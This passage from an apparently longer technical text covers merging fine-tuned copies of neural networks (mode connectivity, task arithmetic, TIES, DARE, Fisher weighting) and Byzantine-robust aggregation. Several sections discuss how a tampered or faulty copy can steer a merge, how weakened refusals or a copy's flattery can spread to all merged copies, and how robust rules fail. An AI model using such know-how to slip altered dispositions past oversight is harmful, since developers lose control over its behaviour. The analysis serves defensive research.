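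Copies made later in training, however, stayed connected. The two CIFAR-10 networks needed 1.5% and 3% of training before the split, and the two ImageNet networks needed 16% and 20%. Because later copies also had less time to move apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and gave every copy a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were the same, so connectivity depended on how long the network had trained before the split, not on how long the copies trained afterward.

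The two-unit network suggests why. Its loss, $(w^2-1)^2$, has two valleys, which researchers call loss basins, with a hump between them at $w = 0$. If one copy starts at 0.01 and the other at −0.01, gradient descent takes them to 1 and −1, and their average, 0, is useless because it is at the top of the hump. If they train together until $w = 0.5$ and then separate, small differences in their data no longer matter, because both copies are well inside the same valley.

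Kwok and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real networks. They changed as little as one weight early in training, then trained the original and the altered copy on identical data in identical order. The two reliably diverged into different basins, but not when the same change was made later in training.

Even when the barrier is low, curvature can vary along the line. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the splitting experiment and found that differences in curvature along the line persist at later split times than differences in loss. An average with a low loss may therefore lie where the loss is more sensitive to further changes in the weights.

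### Why fine-tuned copies usually qualify

Fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model have shared all of its pretraining, far more than the 20% that the ImageNet networks needed. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, unlike models trained from random starts, lie close together in one basin, use similar features and make similar mistakes.

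Averaging works less reliably for language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on tasks such as recognizing paraphrases, can end up in one of a few different basins. Copies in different basins tended to generalize differently to unfamiliar kinds of text. Realigning the copies with the methods from *Git Re-Basin* didn't help, because those methods left every unit where it was.

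A barrier is therefore a useful warning that two models may have different dispositions. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* cites a proof that two models which can't be connected are mechanistically dissimilar, meaning that they reach their answers in different ways. The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence that they are similar. Song and Zheng take connected models to have similar mechanisms, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

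Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, but that more pretraining in some cases made language models less stable during fine-tuning.

### What can disqualify them

Long separate training is the best-studied danger. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks. They merged the copies by task arithmetic, which multiplies the copies' task vectors by a tuned factor and adds them to the base model. As training increased from 256 to 2,048 steps, the copies' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, but the merged model's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.8%.

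The proposed explanation is memorization. Copies learn typical examples early and spend much of the remaining time on unusual ones. One measure of memorization is how much a model's confidence on an example depends on having trained on it. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, this measure rose from 0.21 to 0.45 for hard examples and stayed near zero for easy ones. More than half of the training examples that a parent model got right and the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%. Merging may therefore first lose the rare cases that a copy learns late. But leaving hard examples out of training made the merged models worse, so stopping training earlier is the better remedy.

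Plain averaging was an exception when Horoi and colleagues trained all the weights, because longer training didn't hurt it, but its best score was only 65.9%. With LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to frozen weights, its score fell from 65.4% at 128 steps to 60.3% at 2,048.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found a larger drop in performance in newer language models. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen 3.5 models of up to 4 billion weights in five domains, including mathematics and code. Training ran for between a quarter and five times the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss. Plain averaging worked best with undertrained copies. At five times the optimal length, its performance had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points on average, and by up to 45 in single domains such as mathematics. TIES-Merging improved with training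 beyond the optimum, but it got worse in Horoi and colleagues' experiments. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models and adapters explain the difference.

They also measured the barrier between pairs of copies. It grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35, which they take as evidence that the copies never left their shared basin and that interference within the basin caused the damage. They may be right, but if the barrier is measured in the usual cross-entropy loss, 0.35 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 30% less probability, which isn't negligible. Testing pairs also doesn't establish what happens to an average of all five copies, because that average isn't on the line between any two of them.

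These results are consistent with Frankle and colleagues' finding that longer separate training did no harm, because their copies learned one task from the same data, whereas the copies in the two later studies learned different tasks. The length of separate training seems to matter mainly when the copies learn different things. In extreme cases their features may become incompatible, as Horoi and colleagues note, citing earlier work on merging pairs of highly specialized models.

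High learning rates are another risk. In the two-unit network, a large enough step carries a copy over the hump into the other valley. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which lower learning rates, larger batches and a gradual warm-up of the learning rate kept copies connected even when they split sooner in training. The training algorithm can also matter. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in sufficiently narrow networks, different optimizers can end in solutions with a barrier between them.

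### Weight disentanglement

Being in one basin doesn't guarantee that a merged model keeps what each copy learned. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, asked when task vectors can be added without disturbing each other. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, with no overlap between tasks, and let $\alpha_t$ be the factor that scales its task vector $\tau_t$. They call a network weight disentangled if

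$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_t \alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t,\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task.}\end{cases}$$

In other words, each task vector changes the model's output on its own task and nowhere else.

Network A has this property if one task consists of positive inputs and the other of negative inputs. Training on positive inputs changes only unit 1, because unit 2 is inactive. Suppose one copy learns to output $2x$ for positive inputs by doubling unit 1's output weight, and another learns to output $3x$ for negative inputs by tripling unit 2's. Adding both task vectors gives a network that does both. Averaging the copies is the same as setting each $\alpha_t$ to ½, and gives a network that outputs $1.5x$ for positive inputs and $2x$ for negative ones. Averaging can therefore dilute what each copy learned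 even when disentanglement prevents the tasks from interfering with each other.

To measure disentanglement, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often adding one task's vector changed the model's predictions on another task's data. In CLIP, such changes were rare near the base model and became common when they scaled the task vectors beyond their original size. This fits the observation that task arithmetic works better after fine-tuning for few steps at a small learning rate.

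The ability to combine fine-tuned copies by adding their weight changes comes from pretraining. When eight copies of a randomly initialized network were each fine-tuned on a different task, they averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks. Adding all their task vectors (the weight changes from fine-tuning) to the starting weights gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network. All eight copies had the same starting weights, so a common origin isn't enough unless training has already established what each unit does.

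Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues increased disentanglement by fine-tuning in the tangent space, which means replacing the network with its straight-line approximation around the base model:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta-\theta_0)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The output is now a linear function of the weight changes, so averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the outputs. For the two-unit network around $w = 1$, the approximation is $(2w-1)x$. Copies with $w = 1.1$ and $w = 0.9$ compute $1.2x$ and $0.8x$, and their merge computes $x$. Linearity alone doesn't stop one task's weight changes from affecting the outputs on another task's inputs, but in CLIP the linearized models were also more disentangled. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks, with the share of the separate copies' accuracy that the merge retains in brackets.

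| CLIP model | Before fine-tuning | Merged after ordinary fine-tuning | Merged after tangent-space fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48.4% | 71.4% (76.5%) | 76.5% (85.4%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% (80.0%) | 81.3% (86.0%) |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4% | 85.1% (88.8%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

The linearized model takes two to three times as much computation to run, and about twice the computation and memory to train. With two copies, that removes the computational advantage of merging over running both as an ensemble. The copies also lose some accuracy on their own tasks. In a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, linearizing raised retention from 52.2% to 66.1%, but this loss outweighed the gain, and the merged model's accuracy fell from 54.9% to 41.8%.

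The second line of the definition matters most for dispositions. If it held, a merged model would treat harmful requests just as the base model does, as long as no copy had trained on such requests. But the measurements cover only inputs from the two tasks, so they don't test this. The definition also doesn't apply to copies that learn conflicting responses to the same prompt, because it assumes that tasks never overlap.

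### Using up the common origin

Copies that start from the same pretrained model are easy to average at first, but training them separately on different data moves them apart and makes their changes interfere more. Re-synchronization brings the distance between the copies back to zero, but it doesn't recover what the merge has already lost.

Before each merge, a developer can check for trouble by measuring loss and refusal rates on mixtures of the copies. If the barrier is high, realigning the copies' units probably won't lower it, since they are likely still in matching order. Merging earlier checkpoints is more promising. Horoi and colleagues recommend saving at least one from around the time when validation accuracy levels off, though merging it loses whatever the copy learned afterwards.

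## How the common merging rules treat shared and unshared changes

Plain averaging is only one way to merge copies. Other rules rescale, discard or reweight the copies' changes first, and the choice affects how much of each change the merged model keeps. Suppose three copies have trained separately and changed four weights by these amounts:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
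| Copy A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Copy B | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copy C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Each row is a task vector. Weight 1 rose by similar amounts in all three copies, so that change is shared. Weight 2 hardly changed. The changes to weight 3 conflict, and weight 4 changed only in C.

### Plain averaging and task arithmetic

Plain averaging adds the mean of the task vectors to the base model:

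$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k.$$

Here the mean is (0.8, 0, 0.1, 0.4). It keeps the shared change at full size but shrinks C's change to weight 4 to a third. On weight 3 the changes nearly cancel, so the merged model is close to the base model there and far from all three copies.

Task arithmetic replaces $1/K$ with a factor $\lambda$ that the developer tunes on held-out data:

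$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tau_k.$$

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task arithmetic as a way to add skills to a model and remove them. With $\lambda = 1$, the example gives (2.4, 0, 0.3, 1.2). C's change to weight 4 keeps its full size, but the shared change to weight 1 is about three times as large as in any copy. No choice of $\lambda$ keeps both at their original sizes, because the merged change to weight 1 is always twice the merged change to weight 4.

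This matters less when the copies have little in common. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image-classification tasks were close to orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. The main exceptions were similar tasks, such as two that involve reading digits. Adding orthogonal vectors at full scale leaves each one intact, whereas averaging eight cuts each to an eighth. Copies of an assistant that do overlapping work would probably share more of their changes, and adding up the shared changes would overshoot.

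Developers can also subtract a task vector. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting that task vector from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Weight changes can therefore encode a disposition as well as a skill, and a developer might remove an unwanted trait from a copy before merging it. This requires a task vector for the trait alone, but a copy that picked up the trait while learning a useful task has a single task vector for both.

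### TIES-Merging

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, wanted to stop the copies' changes from shrinking one another. They identified two causes: small, unimportant changes in some copies dilute an important change in another, and changes with opposite signs cancel. TIES (short for trim, elect sign and merge) deals with each in turn. In the example it works like this:

1. **Trim.** Keep only the largest changes in each copy and reset the rest to zero. Keeping two per copy leaves A with (0.9, 0, −0.6, 0), B with (0.7, 0, 0.5, 0) and C with (0.8, 0, 0, 1.2).
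2. **Elect a sign.** Add up the trimmed changes to each weight, which gives (2.4, 0, −0.1, 1.2), and take the sign of each total. Weights 1 and 4 get a plus and weight 3 gets a minus.
3. **Average the values that agree.** For each weight, take the mean of the nonzero changes with the elected sign. Weight 1 gets 0.8, the mean of all three. Weight 3 gets −0.6 from A alone, and weight 4 gets 1.2 from C alone.
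4. **Scale.** Multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to the base model. With $\lambda = 1$, the merged change is (0.8, 0, −0.6, 1.2).

If $\hat\tau_k^{(j)}$ is copy $k$'s trimmed change to weight $j$, the third step computes

$$\tau_{\text{merged}}^{(j)}=\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{k\in S_j}\hat\tau_k^{(j)},$$

where $S_j$ is the set of copies whose change has the elected sign. The default settings keep the largest 20% of each copy's changes and use $\lambda = 1$.

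C's change to weight 4 is three times as large under TIES as under plain averaging, because TIES leaves zeros out of the mean. Yadav and colleagues measured the same effect in real models. When only one model had made a large change to a weight, the plain mean was often small. After trimming, the mean was about the same size whether one model or several had made a large change.

On weight 3, TIES gives the merged model A's value, although the other two copies changed the weight in the opposite direction. Without trimming, the total would have been +0.3, and the merged value would have been 0.45, the mean of B's and C's changes. TIES trimmed C's 0.4 only because C had changed two other weights by more. A copy's changes to one part of the network can therefore reverse the merged change in another. If C had changed weight 4 by 0.3 instead of 1.2, TIES would have kept its 0.4 and weight 3 would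 have gone up.

Sign election also causes much of the rule's error. In a test with small trainable modules added to a model for eleven language tasks, Yadav and colleagues replaced the elected signs with those from a model trained on all the tasks together. The merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1.

TIES doesn't always preserve shared changes either. If all three copies had raised weight 2 by 0.1, TIES would discard that change, while averaging would keep it. Even merging three identical copies of C wouldn't reproduce C, because trimming removes C's change of 0.4. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of changes barely affected performance on the tasks the models had trained for, but they didn't measure dispositions.

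*Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types for Neural Network Model Merging* (2026) points out that the result of TIES also depends on which models a developer merges first, because trimming depends on which vectors go in. In the example, merging A with C and then merging the result with B gives (0.775, 0, 0.5, 1.2), so weight 3 goes up instead of down. Averaging gives the same result in any order if the server weights each intermediate average by the number of copies in it. With TIES, a developer whose copies report at different times should wait and merge them all at once.

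### DARE

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", prepares task vectors for another merging rule. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, randomly set a share $p$ of each copy's changes to zero and enlarge the rest to compensate:

$$\hat\tau_k=\frac{(1-m_k)\odot\tau_k}{1-p}.$$

Each entry of $m_k$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. This masking is meant to reduce how often different copies change the same weight. If two copies each keep a random 10% of their changes, about 1% of the weights will have a change from both.

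The rescaling keeps the expected change the same. With $p = 0.5$, C's change to weight 4 becomes either 2.4 or 0. Averaging over the three copies turns that into 0.8 or 0, and the mean of the two is 0.4, the same as plain averaging gives. DARE by itself therefore doesn't favor unshared changes.

This method works in a large network because each unit adds up thousands of inputs, so the random errors largely cancel. It would work badly in a network with four weights. Yu and colleagues proved that the expected output of a linear layer stays the same, and found that they could drop 90% of the changes in fine-tuned language models with little loss. A mathematics model with 70 billion weights still worked well after losing 99% of its changes, but the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion did not.

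DARE fails when the changes are large. In most of the fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues studied, weights had changed by less than 0.002. One exception was a programming model built on Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further training on 500 billion tokens. When they dropped just 10% of the differences between the programming model's weights and Llama 2's, its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 63.4% to zero. DARE may therefore be unsuitable for copies that learn a lot between merges.

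DARE also gives a different result every time unless the developer fixes the random seed, so two servers that merged the same copies independently would end up with different models. Combining DARE with TIES can change which sign TIES selects. With $p = 0.5$ and no further trimming, weight 3 in the example has eight equally likely outcomes. It goes down in three, up in four, and stays the same in one.

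### Fisher-weighted averaging

Plain averaging, TIES and DARE look only at the changes, and not at how much each copy depends on a weight. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, take this into account:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}^{(j)}=\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k F_k^{(j)}\theta_k^{(j)}}{\sum_k \lambda_k F_k^{(j)}}.$$

Here $F_k^{(j)}$ is the Fisher information of weight $j$ in copy $k$. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the copy's outputs with respect to that weight, so it is high when a small change to the weight would alter the copy's predictions a lot. The developer can set the factors $\lambda_k$ to favor some copies over others. If all the $F$ and all the $\lambda$ are equal, the formula reduces to plain averaging.

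The two-copy example of client drift, with optima at 0 and 4 and curvatures of 1 and 3, shows what this can achieve. Plain averaging of the fully trained copies gives 2. Near an optimum the Fisher information approximates the curvature, and weighting by curvature gives

$$\frac{1\cdot 0+3\cdot 4}{1+3}=3,$$

which is the joint optimum. A single merge thus corrects the bias that repeated plain averaging leaves in place. But the result is exact only because these losses are quadratic and the model has one weight. In a large network, Matena and Raffel store one value per weight and ignore how weights interact. They also warn that the method may work less well when the copies are far apart, because the Fisher information describes only a copy's immediate surroundings.

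Estimating the Fisher information takes about as much computation as training on the same number of examples. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids this extra computation by reusing the squared gradients the training algorithm has already stored. It reports better merges, although performance could suffer if the copies weren't fully trained.

In the three-copy example, the change that Fisher-weighted averaging makes to weight 4 depends on how strongly each copy relies on that weight. The merged change is 0.96 if C relies on it eight times as strongly as A and B each do, but 0.07 if A and B each rely on it eight times as strongly as C. Fisher-weighted averaging can therefore distinguish a copy that left a weight alone because it was irrelevant from one that relies on its current value, while averaging and TIES treat both cases alike.

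Matena and Raffel estimate this dependence from each copy's own training data, so merging could fail to preserve some dispositions. If A's and B's data contain no harmful requests, the weights that help A and B refuse them may look unimportant. If C's training weakened its refusals and its data make those same weights look important, their merged values will be close to C's. Adding harmful requests to the data would reduce this risk too.

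### When an unshared change is unwanted

A developer who merges specialists wants to keep a skill that only one copy has. Re-synchronization also has to preserve what the copies have in common, so a change that only one copy made may be a fault. If C's change to weight 4 makes C flatter its users, TIES gives every copy the full change, while averaging gives every copy a third of it. Every copy then starts the next round with the same change, so further averaging won't shrink it, though new training might.

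Rules built to preserve specialists' skills therefore also tend to preserve other changes that only one copy has, which is a drawback when the goal is uniformity. The copies still match after the merge, but they all now have peculiarities that came from one copy.

Consensus Merging does nearly the opposite of TIES. It counts a weight as important to a copy if that copy's change is large compared with the sum of all the other copies' changes (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, *DisTaC*, 2025). It keeps the weight's merged change only if the weight is important to at least $k$ copies. With $k = 2$, it resets weight 4 to its value in the base model, because the weight is important only to C. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024), which proposed the rule, calls such weights "selfish". In an image classification test, raising $k$ from 1 to 2 increased average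 accuracy from 73.8% to 75.0%, so removing unshared changes doesn't always reduce performance much.

*Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar threshold, keeping a merged change only where enough models accept it. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) instead splits task vectors into shared and unique components, so that a developer can control each separately. That would suit re-synchronization well if the shared component contained the shared dispositions.

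However, the arithmetic alone isn't enough to predict how a merged model will behave. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) found that TIES, with or without DARE, destroyed a trait unique to one parent more thoroughly than plain linear merging did.

### Mixing weights and the size of the changes

A developer can give each copy its own mixing weight $\lambda_k$, which makes the merged change $\sum_k \lambda_k\tau_k$. In the example, mixing weights of 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C move the merged change to weight 3 from +0.1 to −0.18. Doubling a copy's mixing weight has the same effect as doubling all its changes, so equal mixing weights give the copies equal influence only if their task vectors are about the same size.

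Training settings can make those sizes very different. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers for the same number of steps at two learning rates, one ten times the other, and the higher rate produced task vectors five to seven times as large. If all of A's changes were six times as large, plain averaging would move weight 3 by −0.9 and TIES would move it by −3.6. Trimming doesn't help, because it keeps the same share of every copy's changes regardless of their size.

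Yoshida and colleagues then merged eight copies, one of which had trained at the higher rate. Compared with a merge in which all eight used the lower rate, average accuracy fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. Before merging, the copies were almost as accurate as those in the all-lower-rate merge, averaging 89.3% on their own tasks instead of 89.9%.

Their explanation is geometric. If two task vectors are orthogonal and the smaller has $\delta$ times the length of the larger, the cosine similarity between their sum and each of them is

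$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}\ \text{for the larger}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}\ \text{for the smaller.}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. For $\delta = 1/6$, the merged change has a similarity of 0.99 with the larger vector and 0.16 with the smaller one, so it points almost entirely in the larger vector's direction. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the merged model fails to preserve what the copy with the smaller vector learned.

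This conclusion doesn't follow from the geometry alone. When a developer adds the two vectors at full scale, the smaller one keeps its full size. The damage probably comes from the larger vector disturbing the other copy's task, or from the developer lowering $\lambda$ to control the larger vector, which shrinks both.

A small task vector can still be important. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) compared models trained to imitate example answers with models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. The imitation-trained models had task vectors about 30 times as large, and in a simple linear combination these could overwhelm the reasoning skills that the other models had learned through reinforcement learning.

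*Task Alignment* (2026) found that scaling all the vectors down to the length of the smallest one before averaging wasn't an effective remedy. Shrinking a copy's changes can also damage that copy's own performance. Yoshida and colleagues repair this damage by training the shrunken copy to reproduce the original copy's outputs on unlabeled data. This brought accuracy back to 70.0% with task arithmetic and 73.1% with TIES, but it required some extra training before the merge.

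When copies re-synchronize regularly, training them with the same learning rate and method can avoid part of the problem. FedNova's correction would help if some copies take more steps than others.

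## What theory and tests say about averaging when some copies deviate

All the merging rules so far assume that each copy reports the true result of its training. A copy might instead report garbage because its hardware failed, or a harmful change because someone tampered with its data. Researchers call such a copy Byzantine, after a computing problem about generals who can't trust the messages they receive. A Byzantine copy may send any update, by fault or intent. To cover the worst case, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also assumes that Byzantine copies know everything about the system and cooperate with each other.

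Suppose five copies report changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 10 to one weight. The first four average 1.05, but the mean of all five is 2.84. The fifth copy could have set the mean to any value $m$ by reporting $5m - 4.2$. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single copy has this control over any rule that adds up the copies' updates with fixed nonzero coefficients. Plain averaging and task arithmetic are both such rules, so a single contributed model can compromise a merge that uses either.

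TIES-Merging can do even worse than a plain mean. If the fifth copy reported −10 and trimming kept all five values, their total would be negative, so TIES would choose the minus sign and set the merged change to −10, whereas the plain mean would be −1.16.

The median of the original five values is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. Neither would change if the fifth copy's value were a million instead of 10. Byzantine-robust aggregation extends this idea to whole models.

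### Four robust rules

**The coordinate-wise median** takes the median separately for each weight. In the earlier example of three copies, all three raised weight 1 by about 0.8, and only copy C changed weight 4. The median of their task vectors is (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0), so it keeps the shared change and drops C's change to weight 4, which TIES kept at full size.

**The coordinate-wise trimmed mean** drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. The developer has to drop at least as many values at each end as there are Byzantine copies. If a weight is 10 in two of the five copies and 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the others, dropping one value at each end leaves a mean of 4.03, while the median is still 1.1.

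Yin and colleagues analyzed both rules for $K$ copies, $f$ of them Byzantine, with $n$ training examples each from the same source. For strongly convex losses, no algorithm can guarantee an error in the learned weights below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac fK+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right).$$

The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median if each copy has at least about as many examples as there are copies. With 100 copies, the two terms in brackets are equal when ten copies are Byzantine, so those ten roughly double the error. Most of these results apply to copies that send a gradient at every step. For quadratic losses, Yin and colleagues also proved the same rate for a median-based method with a single round of communication, which is closer to merging finished copies once.

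**Krum** picks one copy's update and ignores the others. It works like this:

1. For each copy, compute the squared distance from its update to every other copy's update.
2. Keep the $K-f-2$ smallest of these distances and add them up to get the copy's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score.

In the example with $f = 1$, each score is the sum of two squared distances. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 each score 0.02, the updates 0.9 and 1.2 each score 0.05, and the update 10 scores about 157. Krum breaks the tie by order and returns 1.0. It leaves out the largest distances because otherwise Byzantine copies with extreme updates could influence which of the remaining updates looks most central.

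Blanchard and colleagues proved that if $2f+2<K$ and the gradients aren't too noisy, the update Krum picks points on average in roughly the right direction. For five copies with one Byzantine, their formula requires the typical noise in a gradient to be less than about a quarter of the true gradient's length. Near an optimum the true gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't, so this condition eventually fails. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small modification to Krum that raises the number of Byzantine copies it tolerates to anything below half, and a version that averages several low-scoring updates. When used for re-synchronization, plain Krum loads one copy's model into all the others, which discards everything else the copies learned.

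**The geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The mean has the smallest total squared distance, which is why distant updates influence it so strongly. There is no general formula for the geometric median, but a standard algorithm approaches it by repeatedly averaging the updates, with weights inversely proportional to their distance from the current estimate. *FedSECA* (2024) runs this algorithm for three iterations. In the example, two iterations move the estimate from 2.84 to 1.58 and then 1.21, toward 1.1.

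Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, applied the geometric median to the weights of copies that had trained for several steps, which is the kind of averaging re-synchronization needs. Let $\theta$ be the Byzantine copies' share of the total weight in the merge. For any $\theta$ below half, the distance from the merged model to the optimum is at most

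$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times that of the farthest honest copy. The factor is 2.7 when a fifth of the copies are Byzantine, 6 when two fifths are, and grows without limit as the share approaches half. Their system also hides individual updates from the server to protect privacy, so it works only if even the faulty copies follow the aggregation protocol correctly. The server can't check what it can't see.

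*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares all four rules using a coefficient $\kappa$. The squared distance between a rule's result and the honest copies' mean is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance between an honest copy and that mean. The table omits constant factors.

| Rule | Result for the five updates | Byzantine copies it tolerates | $\kappa$ with 0 of 20 Byzantine | $\kappa$ with 4 of 20 Byzantine |
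|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.84 | none | 0 | unlimited |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.1 | fewer than half | 1 | 1.78 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | fewer than half, with enough trimming | 0 | 0.44 |
| Krum | 1.0 | fewer than $(K-2)/2$ | 1 | 1.33 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | fewer than half | 1 | 1.78 |
| Best possible | | fewer than half | 0 | 0.33 |

If $\kappa$ is 1 when there are no Byzantine copies, the result can still be as far from the mean as a typical copy is. This is harmless if the copies are nearly identical, but not if they have specialized.

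The number of weights can also matter. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that when the spread of updates is limited in every direction, the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can be $\sqrt d$ times the best possible, where $d$ is the number of weights. For a billion weights, that is more than 30,000 times. The table has no such factor because it measures error against the total spread over all weights, which grows with $d$. The $\sqrt d$ factor is a worst case. Better rules used to be too slow for large networks, but *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports one that has strong error bounds, runs fast enough for neural networks and loses little accuracy when no copy deviates.

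### Honest specialists look like faulty copies

Suppose a weight stays at 0 in four copies but moves to 1 in a fifth, which trained on hospital notes. The mean is 0.2, but the median, trimmed mean, Krum and geometric median all give 0, so the merged model keeps nothing of what the specialist learned. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) similarly notes that when language models exchange their internal states, an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information that the others didn't.

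Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested how much accuracy robust averaging rules lose when every copy is honest. They trained 20 copies on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others. When all copies had the same mix of digits, every rule reached about 98% accuracy. When the copies had different digits, the plain mean reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. These models had learned only the two or three most common digits. *FedReFT* (2025) recommends the geometric median as especially suitable when copies have different data, but this experiment suggests the opposite, at least when some of the data are rare.

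Duplicate updates cause similar trouble. In another test, 5 of 25 copies repeated the updates of one honest copy. No rule can filter these out, because they are identical to honest updates. With different data on each copy, Krum reached 37.3% and the median 64.3%, while the plain mean reached 92.7%. Something like this could happen by accident if several copies of an assistant worked for very similar users.

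Even when copies have identical data, the median of their gradients can differ from the mean if the gradients have a skewed distribution. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding copies would not close the gap. The paper warns against using the median or Krum where such distributions are likely, and names language tasks as a typical case.

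No rule for combining the copies can solve the problem completely. If the copy at 1 is Byzantine, the right answer is 0, the mean of the other four. If it is an honest specialist, the right answer is 0.2. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so its answer must be off by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases.

More generally, let a share $p$ of the copies be at distance $D$ from the rest. The two possible right answers are $pD$ apart, so in one case the squared error is at least $p^2D^2/4$. If all the copies are honest, their average squared distance from their mean is $p(1-p)D^2$. Call this spread $G^2$. Then

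$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{p}{4(1-p)}\,G^2.$$

In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues proved the general version for training. In the worst case, the squared slope of the honest copies' joint loss at the point where an algorithm ends up is at least of order $(f/K)\,G^2$, where $G^2$ measures how much the honest copies' gradients differ. No algorithm can get below this bound, however long it runs, because the server lacks the information it would need. Heterogeneity also causes client drift when every copy is honest, but SCAFFOLD can correct that.

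The one exception is a model large enough to fit every copy's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the joint optimum, so the honest copies agree more and more as training goes on, and a Byzantine copy stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the true optimum in this case if the Byzantine share is small enough. This condition may be realistic for copies that learn different facts, but not for copies that learn opposite responses to the same prompt, since no setting of the weights can satisfy both.

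### History, clipping and mixing

A rule that uses only the current round's gradients can miss a small, persistent error. Each gradient is noisy, so a slight push in the wrong direction looks normal, but such pushes add up over thousands of rounds. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that ignores which copy sent what in earlier rounds, as all four rules above do, can be left with a permanent error proportional to the Byzantine share and to the variance of the noise.

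Their remedy is momentum. Each copy sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_k \leftarrow \beta\, m_k + (1-\beta)\, g_k.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. Random noise mostly cancels in the average, which makes a persistent push visible. This works only if the same copies stay Byzantine. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) notes that when a copy recovers from a fault, its running average may still contain the old errors. A one-off merge of finished copies has no earlier rounds to average.

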